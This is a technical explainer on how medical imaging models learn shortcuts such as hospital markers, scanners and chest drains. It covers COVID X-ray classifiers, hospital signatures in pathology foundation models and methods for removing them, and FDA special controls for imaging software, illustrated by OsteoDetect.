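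The researchers also trained two networks to redraw X-rays. One turned images without COVID into images that could pass for COVID ones, and the other did the reverse. During training, other networks learned to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, and a penalty for failing to recover the original when an image was converted and then converted back discouraged unnecessary changes. The redrawn lungs became cloudier or clearer, as expected, but side markers also appeared or disappeared and the image borders changed in brightness. The COVID models usually gave a redrawn image the opposite label, so the redrawing had altered features the models used, but this test doesn't show whether the lungs or the markers mattered more.

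To measure the effect of the markers alone, the team swapped them between an X-ray with COVID and one without. In the pair they published, the model's probability of COVID for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. For the positive image it fell only slightly, from 99.995% to 98.7%. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's probability more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's probability as much.

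Patients' shoulders were higher in the COVID images than in the others. When the team moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the model's estimated probability of COVID rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. The model would still have classified the X-ray as negative, but the position of the shoulders evidently affected its output.

These are paired tests, like the ones with surgical ink. They are better evidence of a shortcut than the heat maps because they directly measure the change in the score. One published pair isn't enough to estimate the average size of the effect.

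### Why Valencia did not solve the problem

Even when the images came from a single region, a model could separate positive from negative ones by recognising which collection each came from. All the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. DeGrave and colleagues had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

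Hospitals often X-ray sicker patients from front to back instead of from back to front. In Valencia, 58.1% of the COVID images used the front-to-back view, compared with 4.7% of the others. Applied to these published figures, the formula from the pneumonia study gives an AUC of 0.77 for a program that used only the direction of the view to detect COVID.

The team suspected that shortcuts had also raised the external scores, since some shortcuts, such as the chest drain, work at every hospital. They trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the direction of the view, which had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on the other dataset. The team concluded that only a minority of the COVID models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

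That may be true, but a network's ability to detect a feature doesn't prove that a COVID model uses it. The direction of the view would also have been a poor guide across these two datasets because the pattern reversed. The front-to-back view accounted for 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the NIH images, so a model that had learned to rely on it would have scored lower on the other dataset.

Some standard remedies can't work on such data. One is to train a network so that its internal representations contain no information about where an image came from. If source and diagnosis coincide, this would also remove the information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute images both with and without COVID.

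Careful curation may reduce these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate a collection's COVID images from the rest, the shortcut is present. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, because the networks detect only the kinds they were built for.

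### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni had shown in April 2020 that a network could easily recognise these collections with most of the lungs hidden. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the centre with a 300-by-300-pixel black square, and trained an early type of CNN to identify the source collection. The AUC was 0.928 for distinguishing the COVID repository from the NIH images, 0.987 for distinguishing it from a Stanford collection and 0.993 for distinguishing it from the children's X-rays on Kaggle. If all the COVID cases in a dataset come from the repository and the other images come from one of these collections, a network can get the same scores for detecting COVID just by recognising the source.

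In a second experiment, again with the lungs hidden, they trained the network to separate the COVID repository from two of the other collections and tested it against the third. The AUC fell to 0.68 with the NIH images left out of training, 0.62 with Stanford's and 0.36, which is worse than guessing, with the children's. The children's X-rays looked unlike either collection used as negative examples in training, so the network tended to classify them as COVID.

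The fall suggests that the high scores depended on using the same negative collections for training and testing. It doesn't show that any published COVID model had ignored the lungs, because the researchers trained their own networks on the blacked-out images. The marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues partly address this limitation. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021), Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues proposed hiding or isolating the lungs as part of a standard set of checks.

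Dack and Dai could still identify the source of X-rays cropped to the lungs, so training only on that area would not have been a reliable fix.

### The reviews, and whether hospitals used the models

Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a machine learning model for diagnosing COVID or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, examined 62 in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use, according to *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, an account from the University of Cambridge, which led the review. The reviewers rated 55 of the 62 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect and the other seven at unclear risk. Forty-eight papers reported only internal tests of their models. Sixteen used the collection of children's X-rays as a comparison group.

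The university says the verdict covers more than 300 models. The reviewers had excluded most of those before the detailed stage because the papers did not explain the methods well enough for anyone to reproduce them. Poor documentation is a good reason not to use a model on patients, but it is not evidence that the model learned a shortcut. The reviewers assessed the papers and did not test the models.

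In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) identified more than 100 public collections and found only nine documented well enough for a proper assessment of bias. Most of the datasets used in 201 peer-reviewed papers were not among the nine. Many collections reused images from others, so the same image could easily end up in both the training and test sets.

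Hospitals probably used these models to diagnose very few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that complete information was unavailable but that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Hospitals normally diagnosed COVID with a laboratory test, and two European radiology societies strongly advised against using chest X-rays as the first test, as *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* notes. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed one model, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

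It is also unclear whether regulators in the United States or the European Union authorised any of these models. Accounts from the Allen School and the University of Cambridge mention no authorisation, but neither covers regulatory records, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

### Should developers have to explain a model's output?

DeGrave and colleagues argued that explanation methods should be required before clinical use. An external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, and a drop in score doesn't reveal its cause. Their heat maps suggested features to investigate, and the swaps confirmed that some of them affected the models' predictions.

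Also in 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a model's decision about a single patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to an infection there or to some peculiarity of the scan. A doctor who expects to find an infection may assume the model responded to one. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe.

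A COVID model by Bassi and Attux illustrates their concern. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) reports that the model's heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet its performance differed between internal and external data, a sign of dataset bias. A doctor looking at those maps would have had little reason to doubt the model. Written explanations can mislead in the same way, as when two of the models described earlier gave fluent reasons for calling a collapsed lung normal.

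The two positions concern different uses of explanations, so they conflict less than they seem to. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to audit a model before anyone relied on it, and they could check each suspicion by editing images, which a doctor with one patient and one heat map can't do. Janizek similarly told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only across many. The COVID study supports requiring developers to run such an audit, but offers little support for showing doctors a heat map with every result.

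There is still disagreement over whether testing alone is enough. The chest drain shortcut is the best argument that it isn't, but researchers exposed it by scoring the model separately on patients with and without drains, which is also a form of testing. Explanation methods are most useful when nobody yet knows which groups to compare.

### Pooling heat maps across a test set

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tried to make heat maps more useful for audits by combining them across many images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes their method, OSCAR, which compares three models: one suspected of using a shortcut, one trained on balanced data for the same task, and one that predicts the suspected shortcut.

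In the chest X-ray experiment, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers deliberately trained the first model on 4,975 images of women with fluid and 4,975 of men without it, plus 25 of women without fluid and 25 of men with it. They made a heat map for every test image and model, divided it into regions and ranked the regions by importance. They then used each region's median rank across the test set to produce an overall ranking for each model.

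The researchers then measured how closely the suspect model's ranking followed the sex model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking explained. The result was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of CNN and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, where 0 means no remaining relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It fell towards zero as they added more women without fluid and men with fluid to the training data.

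The experiment also supports the distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. With the first type of CNN, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the suspect model's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.924, and from the balanced model's with an AUC of 0.909. These scores are close even though the suspect model had a strong shortcut and the balanced model was trained to avoid it, whereas the pooled heat maps do distinguish the two models.

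OSCAR partly answers the objection to heat maps, because it replaces a person's impression of a few pictures with a statistical test on the whole set. It still depends on the quality of the maps, and using it requires suspecting a particular shortcut and having labels for it. The researchers tested it on sex, not on hospitals or COVID. It would also have been hard to apply to the mixed collections of 2020, because the second model needs COVID and non-COVID images from each source.

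The researchers used the results to try to repair the models by reducing the influence of regions linked to the shortcut and increasing the influence of regions linked to the task. They judged the repair by accuracy in the worst-performing of four groups (men and women, with and without fluid). In a separate experiment on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75% for one type of CNN. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for that type and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. Clues to sex seemed to be spread across the whole chest X-ray, and the fluid was not always in the same place, so there was no small region whose influence could be reduced.

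## Foundation models that encode the hospital, and attempts to remove it

Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from a few hundred positive X-rays gathered from scattered sources. Foundation models learn from far larger and more varied collections, which might make them less dependent on any one hospital's practices. The best evidence on this comes from pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, where developers have pretrained models on as many as 3.1 million slides.

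A pathology foundation model converts each small patch of a slide into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. Developers can then train a small classifier on the features without changing the model. Pretraining mostly uses unlabelled images and favours features that capture recurring patterns. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that these patterns can include the effects of staining and scanning as well as biology. Any classifier built on the features may therefore be able to use the hospital as a shortcut.

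### How PathoROB compares tissue with hospital

In June 2026 Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published PathoROB, a public benchmark that measures how strongly a pathology model's features depend on the hospital an image came from. It contains around 100,000 tissue patches of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and two other institutions. The team tested 20 foundation models and could identify the hospital from their features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

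A classifier may be able to read the hospital from a model's features even if the hospital has no effect on the diagnosis, as with the scanner in the hip X-rays. PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, therefore compares the influence of hospital and tissue on which patches have similar features. For each patch, the researchers find its nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar features, and leave out any from the same slide. They count the neighbours that show the same tissue but come from another hospital (S), and those that show different tissue but come from the same hospital (H). They ignore neighbours that match on both or on neither, because these don't separate the two influences. Adding up the counts for all patches gives the index:

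Robustness index = S / (S + H)

Suppose a tumour patch from the invented North hospital has 11 nearest neighbours: six tumour patches and one normal patch from North, and three tumour patches and one normal patch from South. Only the three tumour patches from South and the normal patch from North count, so this patch alone would give an index of 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. An index above 0.5 means that tissue has more influence than the hospital.

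The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), but none reached 1.

Some scores on individual datasets are much lower than the averages across datasets. Grisi and colleagues calculated the index for 20 pathology models on Camelyon, the part of PathoROB that contains tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals. The table shows five of them, along with DINOv2-B, a general model trained on everyday photographs. The accuracy columns show how well the nearest neighbours identified the tissue and the hospital. Guessing would give 50% for each.

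| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 |

CONCH and Hibou-L were equally good at recognising tumours, but their robustness indices were 0.662 and 0.013. A developer comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. DINOv2-B had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours. Pretraining on tissue slides evidently doesn't guarantee that tissue will influence a model more than the hospital does.

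A weakness of the index is that two models' scores may be based on largely different patches. On Camelyon, most of a patch's nearest neighbours match it on both tissue and hospital, so the index ignores them. Patches with no other neighbours do not count towards the score, and only 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the model.

Grisi and colleagues proposed an alternative that gives every patch a score. They measure the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches of each kind, however far away those are. If D<sub>S</sub> is the distance to the same tissue from another hospital and D<sub>H</sub> the distance to different tissue from the same hospital, then:

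Margin = (D<sub>H</sub> − D<sub>S</sub>) / (D<sub>H</sub> + D<sub>S</sub>)

A negative margin means the hospital has more influence on that patch. Even Virchow2 had a margin of zero or less on 12.9% of patches, and Hibou-L had one on 99.3%. The margin ranked the models in nearly the same order as the index (rank correlation 0.95), so the index's weaknesses matter more for finding a model's vulnerable patches than for choosing between models.

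According to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), earlier studies found that the models' features encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. That is too sweeping for these datasets. The tissue usually has more influence, although the hospital is still easy to identify. The typical patch had a positive margin in 13 of the 20 models on Camelyon, in 19 on a set of four cancer types and in all 20 on oesophageal tissue.

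### What happens when hospital and diagnosis coincide

PathoROB also tests whether classifiers trained on the features will use the hospital as a shortcut. The method is similar to the one Zech and colleagues used with five cohorts in their pneumonia study. Researchers train simple classifiers to recognise tissue, using a series of training sets in which the link between hospital and tissue increases in steps from none to complete. Every training set is the same size, with the same number of patches from each hospital and of each class. They then test each classifier on images in which hospital and tissue are unrelated.

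In one example from BIFOLD, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured what share of its advantage over guessing each model lost. This is a fairer comparison than the fall in accuracy alone. For example, if one model's accuracy on a two-way task drops from 95% to 79.2% and another's drops from 60% to 50%, both have fallen by about a sixth, but the first model has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing and the second has lost all of it.

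On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, the average loss as the link grew stronger ranged from 6.5% for the MOOZY model to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. In the three PathoROB datasets, models with a higher robustness index lost less (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92). A developer can therefore use the index to identify a model at risk before training a classifier on it.

This independent check is useful because Aignostics, which helped create the benchmark, also uses it to promote its own foundation model, Atlas 2. Other developers now train their models to be more robust and report their PathoROB scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the average index of every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores tended to converge at about 0.9. Nearest-neighbour classification got slightly worse. Grisi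 and colleagues established the link between the index and later errors mostly on models without such adjustment, so it may be weaker for models tuned to do well on such tests.

### Removing the hospital from the features

The most direct repair is to remove the information that identifies the hospital from the model's features. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left the foundation model unchanged and added a small network that transforms its features. Two classifiers use the transformed features, one to predict the disease and the other to predict the hospital. Zhang trained the added network to reduce the disease classifier's errors and increase the hospital classifier's errors, which makes the hospital harder to identify.

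Zhang tested the method on two types of breast cancer. With features from the foundation model UNI, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, and the AUC for the disease fell from 0.98 to 0.96. Across 11 models, the disease AUC never fell by more than 0.02. The method worked less well on Phikon-v2, where the hospital AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

Removing the hospital information appears to harm diagnosis only slightly, but the test was easy. Zhang used 20 slides from each of four hospitals, all from white women aged 60 to 79, and kept only patches that another foundation model had confidently assigned to the correct cancer type. The training data came from the same hospitals, so the results don't show whether the method improves diagnosis at a new hospital, which is the main reason to remove the information.

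The low hospital AUC may also be misleading. Zhang does not report training a new hospital classifier on the finished features, and a new one might do better than the one the added network was trained against. Müller and Berens ran this kind of check on a similar method, using chest X-rays and removing information about the patient's sex. A new classifier could still identify the sex 69% of the time after the removal.

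A simpler approach is to subtract each hospital's average features from those of its slides. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tried this on stomach tissue with GenBio-PathFM, the model with the highest index in the table above. The accuracy of a classifier that identified the hospital fell from 91% to 71%, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. A more thorough correction lowered it to between 57% and 59% but did not improve the diagnosis any further.

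Subtracting averages requires a batch of slides from each hospital, including any new one. It is also risky if the hospitals treat different kinds of patients. If most of North's slides show cancer and most of South's don't, subtracting each hospital's average will also remove some of the difference between cancer and healthy tissue.

None of these methods is a complete fix. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that in the PathoROB study, the drop in performance between hospitals persisted even when adjusting the stain colours and correcting the features were done together.

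### Splitting the features in two

Another way to deal with a confounder is to represent it separately from the disease. Müller and Berens trained networks that reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the confounder. During training, they penalized any statistical relationship between the two pairs. The disease classifier received only the disease pair, which should contain little information about the confounder.

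In the chest X-ray experiment, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, sex and diagnosis followed the same pattern. The researchers tested the networks on ordinary images and on a set in which the pattern was reversed. The table compares some of the methods. Rebalancing means repeating images of the rarer combinations during training. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure how closely the pairs of numbers are related.

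| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, reversed test | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Removal, similar to Zhang's method | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Splitting with distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Splitting with distance correlation, plus rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
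| Splitting with mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

The best splitting methods made the patient's sex almost impossible to predict from the disease features. But their AUC on the reversed test was only 0.01 higher than with rebalancing alone, well within the variation between training runs. For this task, most of the benefit came from repeating the rare images.

Splitting helped more with retinal scans to which the researchers had added an artificial pattern. On the reversed test, the AUC was 0.74 with no repair, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both rebalancing and distance correlation. The researchers concluded that this combination offered the best balance of performance and training time. On the X-rays described above, using mutual information instead took about 15 times as many passes through the data as ordinary training and nearly nine times as many minutes.

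The main drawback of splitting is that someone must label the confounder in every training image. The method also addresses only the labeled confounder, and a network may then rely on another one. Müller and Berens trained fairly small networks from scratch and used sex and an artificial pattern as confounders, so their results are only indirect evidence that splitting would remove a hospital's signature from a large pretrained model.

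### Calibrating to equal prevalence

Kina and Petersen adjust the scores without changing the features. The rescaling they used for chest drains, which treats the disease as equally common in every group, also works for hospitals.

Odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. For a common prevalence of 50%, the correction is:

New odds = old odds × (share of the group without the disease / share with it)

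In the invented example from the start, 40% of North's X-rays and 10% of South's show pneumonia. Suppose a model gives an X-ray from North a score of 0.50 and one from South a score of 0.20. The North X-ray's odds of pneumonia are 1, and multiplying by 60/40 gives 1.5, or a new score of 0.60. The South X-ray's odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 90/10 gives 2.25, or a new score of 0.69. The South X-ray now has the higher score because its original odds were 2.25 times the usual odds at its hospital, while the North X-ray's were 1.5 times.

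In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction to each group's validation images instead of using the formula. Besides the CNN described earlier, they tested MedImageInsight, a medical foundation model, without changing its features. The correction lowered its AUC from 0.90 to 0.73 on images where relying on the drain gave the right answer, and raised it from 0.64 to 0.89 where it gave the wrong one. The correction seems to have gone too far, since the model now did better where the drain was misleading, but the lower of the two AUCs still rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

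This correction takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the foundation model. It is also easier to find out which hospital a patient attended than whether the patient has a drain. But a new hospital would first need enough labelled images to fit its own correction. The corrected scores no longer give the patient's actual probability of disease unless someone adjusts them for the local prevalence.

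Kina and Petersen also tried a version that needs the drain labels only during training. It adds a penalty when patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores depending on whether they have a drain. With MedImageInsight, this gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89, slightly better overall than rescaling the scores afterwards.

### What a repair can throw away

If the original scores in the North and South example were accurate, the patient at North had a 50% chance of pneumonia and the patient at South had a 20% chance. A doctor should then treat the patient at North first, but the corrected scores put the patient at South first. North takes sicker patients, so knowing a patient's hospital helps predict how likely they are to have pneumonia.

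The same is true of some wards and scanners, including portable X-ray machines. Removing every trace of the machine may also remove information that helps predict the disease.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a mathematical version of this objection in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They were concerned with privacy, since a hospital might want to share a foundation model's features for detecting pneumothorax without revealing who had a chest drain. A standard method transforms the features so that their averages are the same for patients with and without drains, and a linear classifier trained on the transformed features then can't separate the two groups.

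But pneumothorax is much more common in the group with drains. In the 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital that He and colleagues used, about 88% of images with a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a useful score averages 1 point higher for patients with a pneumothorax, whether or not they have a drain. The average score will then be 0.77 points higher in the group with drains, only because more of them have the disease.

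The transformation can make the averages equal either by removing the score's ability to detect pneumothorax or by changing the scores of patients with drains. If it lowers all of those patients' scores by 0.77 points, the gap between a typical patient with both a drain and a pneumothorax and a typical patient with neither shrinks from 1 point to 0.23. The presence of a drain can also still be inferred from the score, because among patients with the same diagnosis, those with drains now have lower scores.

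He and colleagues proposed removing only the differences between patients who have the same diagnosis. In the example, the score already does not differ between such patients, so it could stay. In tests on three foundation models, this recovered most of the accuracy in detecting pneumothorax that the standard method had lost. The method needs labels for both the disease and the drain, but only to fit the transformation. Its guarantee holds only for linear classifiers on the data used for fitting, so a more complex classifier might still detect the drain.

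The proof applies when the hospital, or another feature such as a drain, is linked to the diagnosis. Zhang describes the breast cancer data as balanced between diseases and hospitals, and choosing patients of similar age and background made real differences between the hospitals' patients less likely. The small loss of disease AUC that Zhang reports is therefore weak evidence against the objection.

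### Telling the scanner from the patient

Whether to remove a hospital's signature depends on how much of it comes from equipment and how much from patients. The clearest evidence would come from recording the same tissue or patient on two machines. The disease is then the same in both images, so any change in the score must come from the equipment or the way staff used it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* includes a test of this kind, in which a model must find the matching tissue among 256 candidates after the scanner or stain changes.

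This is harder with X-rays, because a second image exposes the patient to more radiation. A hospital with two similar machines could instead assign patients to them at random. The two groups would then be about equally ill, so a consistent difference in the model's scores would probably be due to the machines.

Researchers can also adjust for what they know about the patients. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features that models extracted from brain scans. The score for identifying the site stayed at 0.94 for a model pretrained on brain scans and fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for an untrained network. Age, sex and diagnosis therefore explained little of the site's signature, though unrecorded differences, such as how much patients moved their heads, could still contribute. The untrained network's score also suggests that the signature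 is plain enough in the images to be picked up without pretraining.

None of this shows whether a ward or scanner helps to predict disease. To find out, researchers would need to compare patients with similar recorded symptoms and test results, check whether adding the ward improves the prediction of a confirmed diagnosis, and then repeat the comparison at hospitals that use different machines. If the improvement persists, the ward probably carries information about the patients, but if it disappears when the machines change, the model was relying on the equipment.

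Even real information about severity may be better kept out of the image model, because a doctor who already knows the patient's ward could count that information twice. Software could instead take the ward as a separate input, as Badgeley and colleagues suggested for the patient's details.

Few published studies that adapt foundation models to medical imaging include the evidence needed to settle such questions. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 of these studies in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*. They could confirm that 173 (24.5%) had tested the adapted model on independent external data. Only 10 (1.4%) reported whether the predicted probabilities were accurate or how uncertain they were.

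## What the FDA asks before an imaging model is sold

A company generally has to submit test results to the FDA before it can sell an imaging model in the United States, although researchers can publish one without testing it at another hospital.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk: low (class I), moderate (class II) and high (class III). All device makers must register their devices, report injuries and follow rules on manufacturing quality. Class II devices usually must also meet special controls, which are binding requirements written for one type of device. Most AI devices are in class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

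A class II device usually reaches the market through the 510(k) route. The maker compares it with a device already legally sold, called the predicate, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA explains that an AI device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI if it has the same intended use and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

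If a low- or moderate-risk device is too new to have a predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request. When the FDA grants one, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and later products can use that device as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

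The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, but the FDA's own list was already longer. It had 1,524 entries, the latest dated 30 March, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). RT Medical, a Brazilian company, counted 1,164 radiology devices on the list. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices for the list by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms.

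### Special controls for imaging software

Four sets of special controls in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations cover most software used to look for disease in medical images.

| Rule | What the software does | What the maker has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Helps a doctor judge whether a lesion is cancer | Doctors do better with the software |
| 892.2070 | Draws a doctor's attention to suspicious areas | Doctors do better with the software |
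| 892.2080 | Alerts doctors to urgent cases | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait for review |
| 892.2090 | Finds and characterises a disease or injury | Doctors do better with the software |

The product's intended use determines which rule applies. The FDA (2020) classifies triage software separately from software that marks suspicious areas, even though the same network could do both jobs.

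All four rules have nearly the same requirement for test data. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires a test set with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", such as groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders", by the patient's other diseases and by how the image was acquired. Each group must have enough cases to estimate the software's performance with a confidence interval. The wording is almost identical in the rules for software that marks suspicious areas (reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws) and for triage software (published on the federal site govinfo).

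A company therefore has a legal duty to test for the kind of problem that Zech, Badgeley and Oakden-Rayner found. But the rules let the company and the FDA's reviewers decide which confounders are clinically relevant. The cancer rule gives examples only in its labelling requirements: the characteristics of the lesion and organ, the stage of disease and the imaging equipment. The corresponding list in 892.2090 adds patient demographics, medical history and the user's experience. Neither list includes treatment, although a chest drain could count as medical history.

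The rules also set no minimum score for any group. A company has to measure how well its software works on, say, images from an older scanner, and the FDA judges whether the result is good enough.

Neither 892.2060 nor 892.2090 states that the test images must be separate from the training images or come from other hospitals. A newer rule does require separate data for software that takes measurements from images and has a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker change the device in agreed ways without a new submission. Under the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, the test set "must be independent from data used in training/development", and the maker must describe the training data by confounder as well. The FDA added this rule to the Code in June 2026 but had imposed the controls on the first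 device of the type in February 2023. "Independent" could still mean different patients from the same hospital, which would make the test internal.

### OsteoDetect

The fourth rule in the table, 892.2090, began with OsteoDetect, for which the FDA granted Imagen Technologies' De Novo request in May 2018. The software looks for fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone, which people often break in a fall. It draws a box around a suspected fracture, and the doctor looks at the marked and original X-rays together. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *OsteoDetect*, is detailed enough to check how the agency dealt with confounders.

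Imagen tested the software alone on 1,000 wrist X-rays, half taken from back to front and half from the side. Three hand surgeons examined each image, and a fracture counted as present if at least two found one. The software had an AUC of 0.965, a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 90.2%. Imagen had set the threshold to give 95% sensitivity on images held back from training, so sensitivity was slightly lower on the test images.

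All 1,000 images came from one site, whose name the FDA removed from the public version. Imagen had not used these images to develop the model, but it is unclear from the summary whether it had used others from the same site, so the test may have been internal. The images came from three makes of X-ray machine, and the FDA authorised OsteoDetect for use with only those three. This is a sensible protection against scanner effects, because the company makes no claim about machines it hasn't tested.

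Imagen also looked for effects of the machine, image contrast, the patient's age and sex, and whether the wrist was in a cast. It reported separate results for patients over 80 and for X-rays taken after surgery, which made up a third of the test set. The table splits the results by whether the X-ray was taken after surgery. Its last column is calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and share of flags that were correct, and does not appear in the summary.

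| View | After surgery | Sensitivity | Specificity | Images with a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to front | No | 90.4% | 93.4% | 23% |
| Back to front | Yes | 92.0% | 77.9% | 54% |
| Side | No | 94.0% | 95.1% | 19% |
| Side | Yes | 92.1% | 75.0% | 51% |

Among wrists without a fracture, the software wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of those with no surgery and 22% to 25% of those X-rayed after surgery. The confidence intervals for the two groups are far apart in both views. These figures are hard to reconcile with the summary's statement that potential confounders "such as sex, age, or post-surgical imaging" did not statistically affect performance. Surgery is also missing from the list of factors in Imagen's statistical model, so it is unclear what test the statement is based on.

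Surgery was a confounder in this test set because fractures were more than twice as common in X-rays taken after surgery as in the others. A program that recognised only surgery would have had an AUC of about 0.66, by the formula from the pneumonia study. OsteoDetect was clearly doing much more than that, because its AUC was 0.926 on the post-surgical images alone, where recognising surgery could not help.

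The extra false alarms could still be partly due to a shortcut, if metal plates and screws raised the score. But a wrist healing after an operation may also look more like a broken one. If surgery had raised every score, the software should also have missed fewer fractures in that group, and there was no consistent sign of this.

The software is for adults with a suspected fracture, and many patients X-rayed after surgery already have a diagnosis. Like the patients with chest drains in the NIH collection, they had already been treated, but here they made the overall specificity look worse than it was for everyone else. OsteoDetect's user manual gives separate results for patients with and without surgery, but the warnings quoted in the decision summary do not mention surgery. The special controls require warnings about patient groups for which a device may not perform as expected, and patients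 X-rayed after surgery seem to qualify because their false alarm rate was at least three times as high.

For the second test, 24 clinicians read 200 cases from the same collection with and without the software, at least a month apart. Their AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.889, their sensitivity from 74.7% to 80.3% and their specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%. Imagen reported improvements regardless of machine, cast or surgery. This is good evidence that OsteoDetect helps doctors with patients like these, but it all comes from the same site.

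### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is much more specific about shortcuts than the special controls. It describes models that learn features "unique to specific scanners, patient subpopulations, or clinical sites" and unrelated to the disease. Its examples include a dataset in which every image of a diseased patient came from the same instrument, and a ruler that appears in photographs of melanoma, much like the scale bars that skewed Moleanalyzer pro's results. The FDA warns that if a company doesn't find such confounders, a model may make "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions based on irrelevant characteristics".

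The agency also recognises that an internal test can miss the fault, so it recommends that test data generally come from sites not used in development, and that the developers have no access to the test data.

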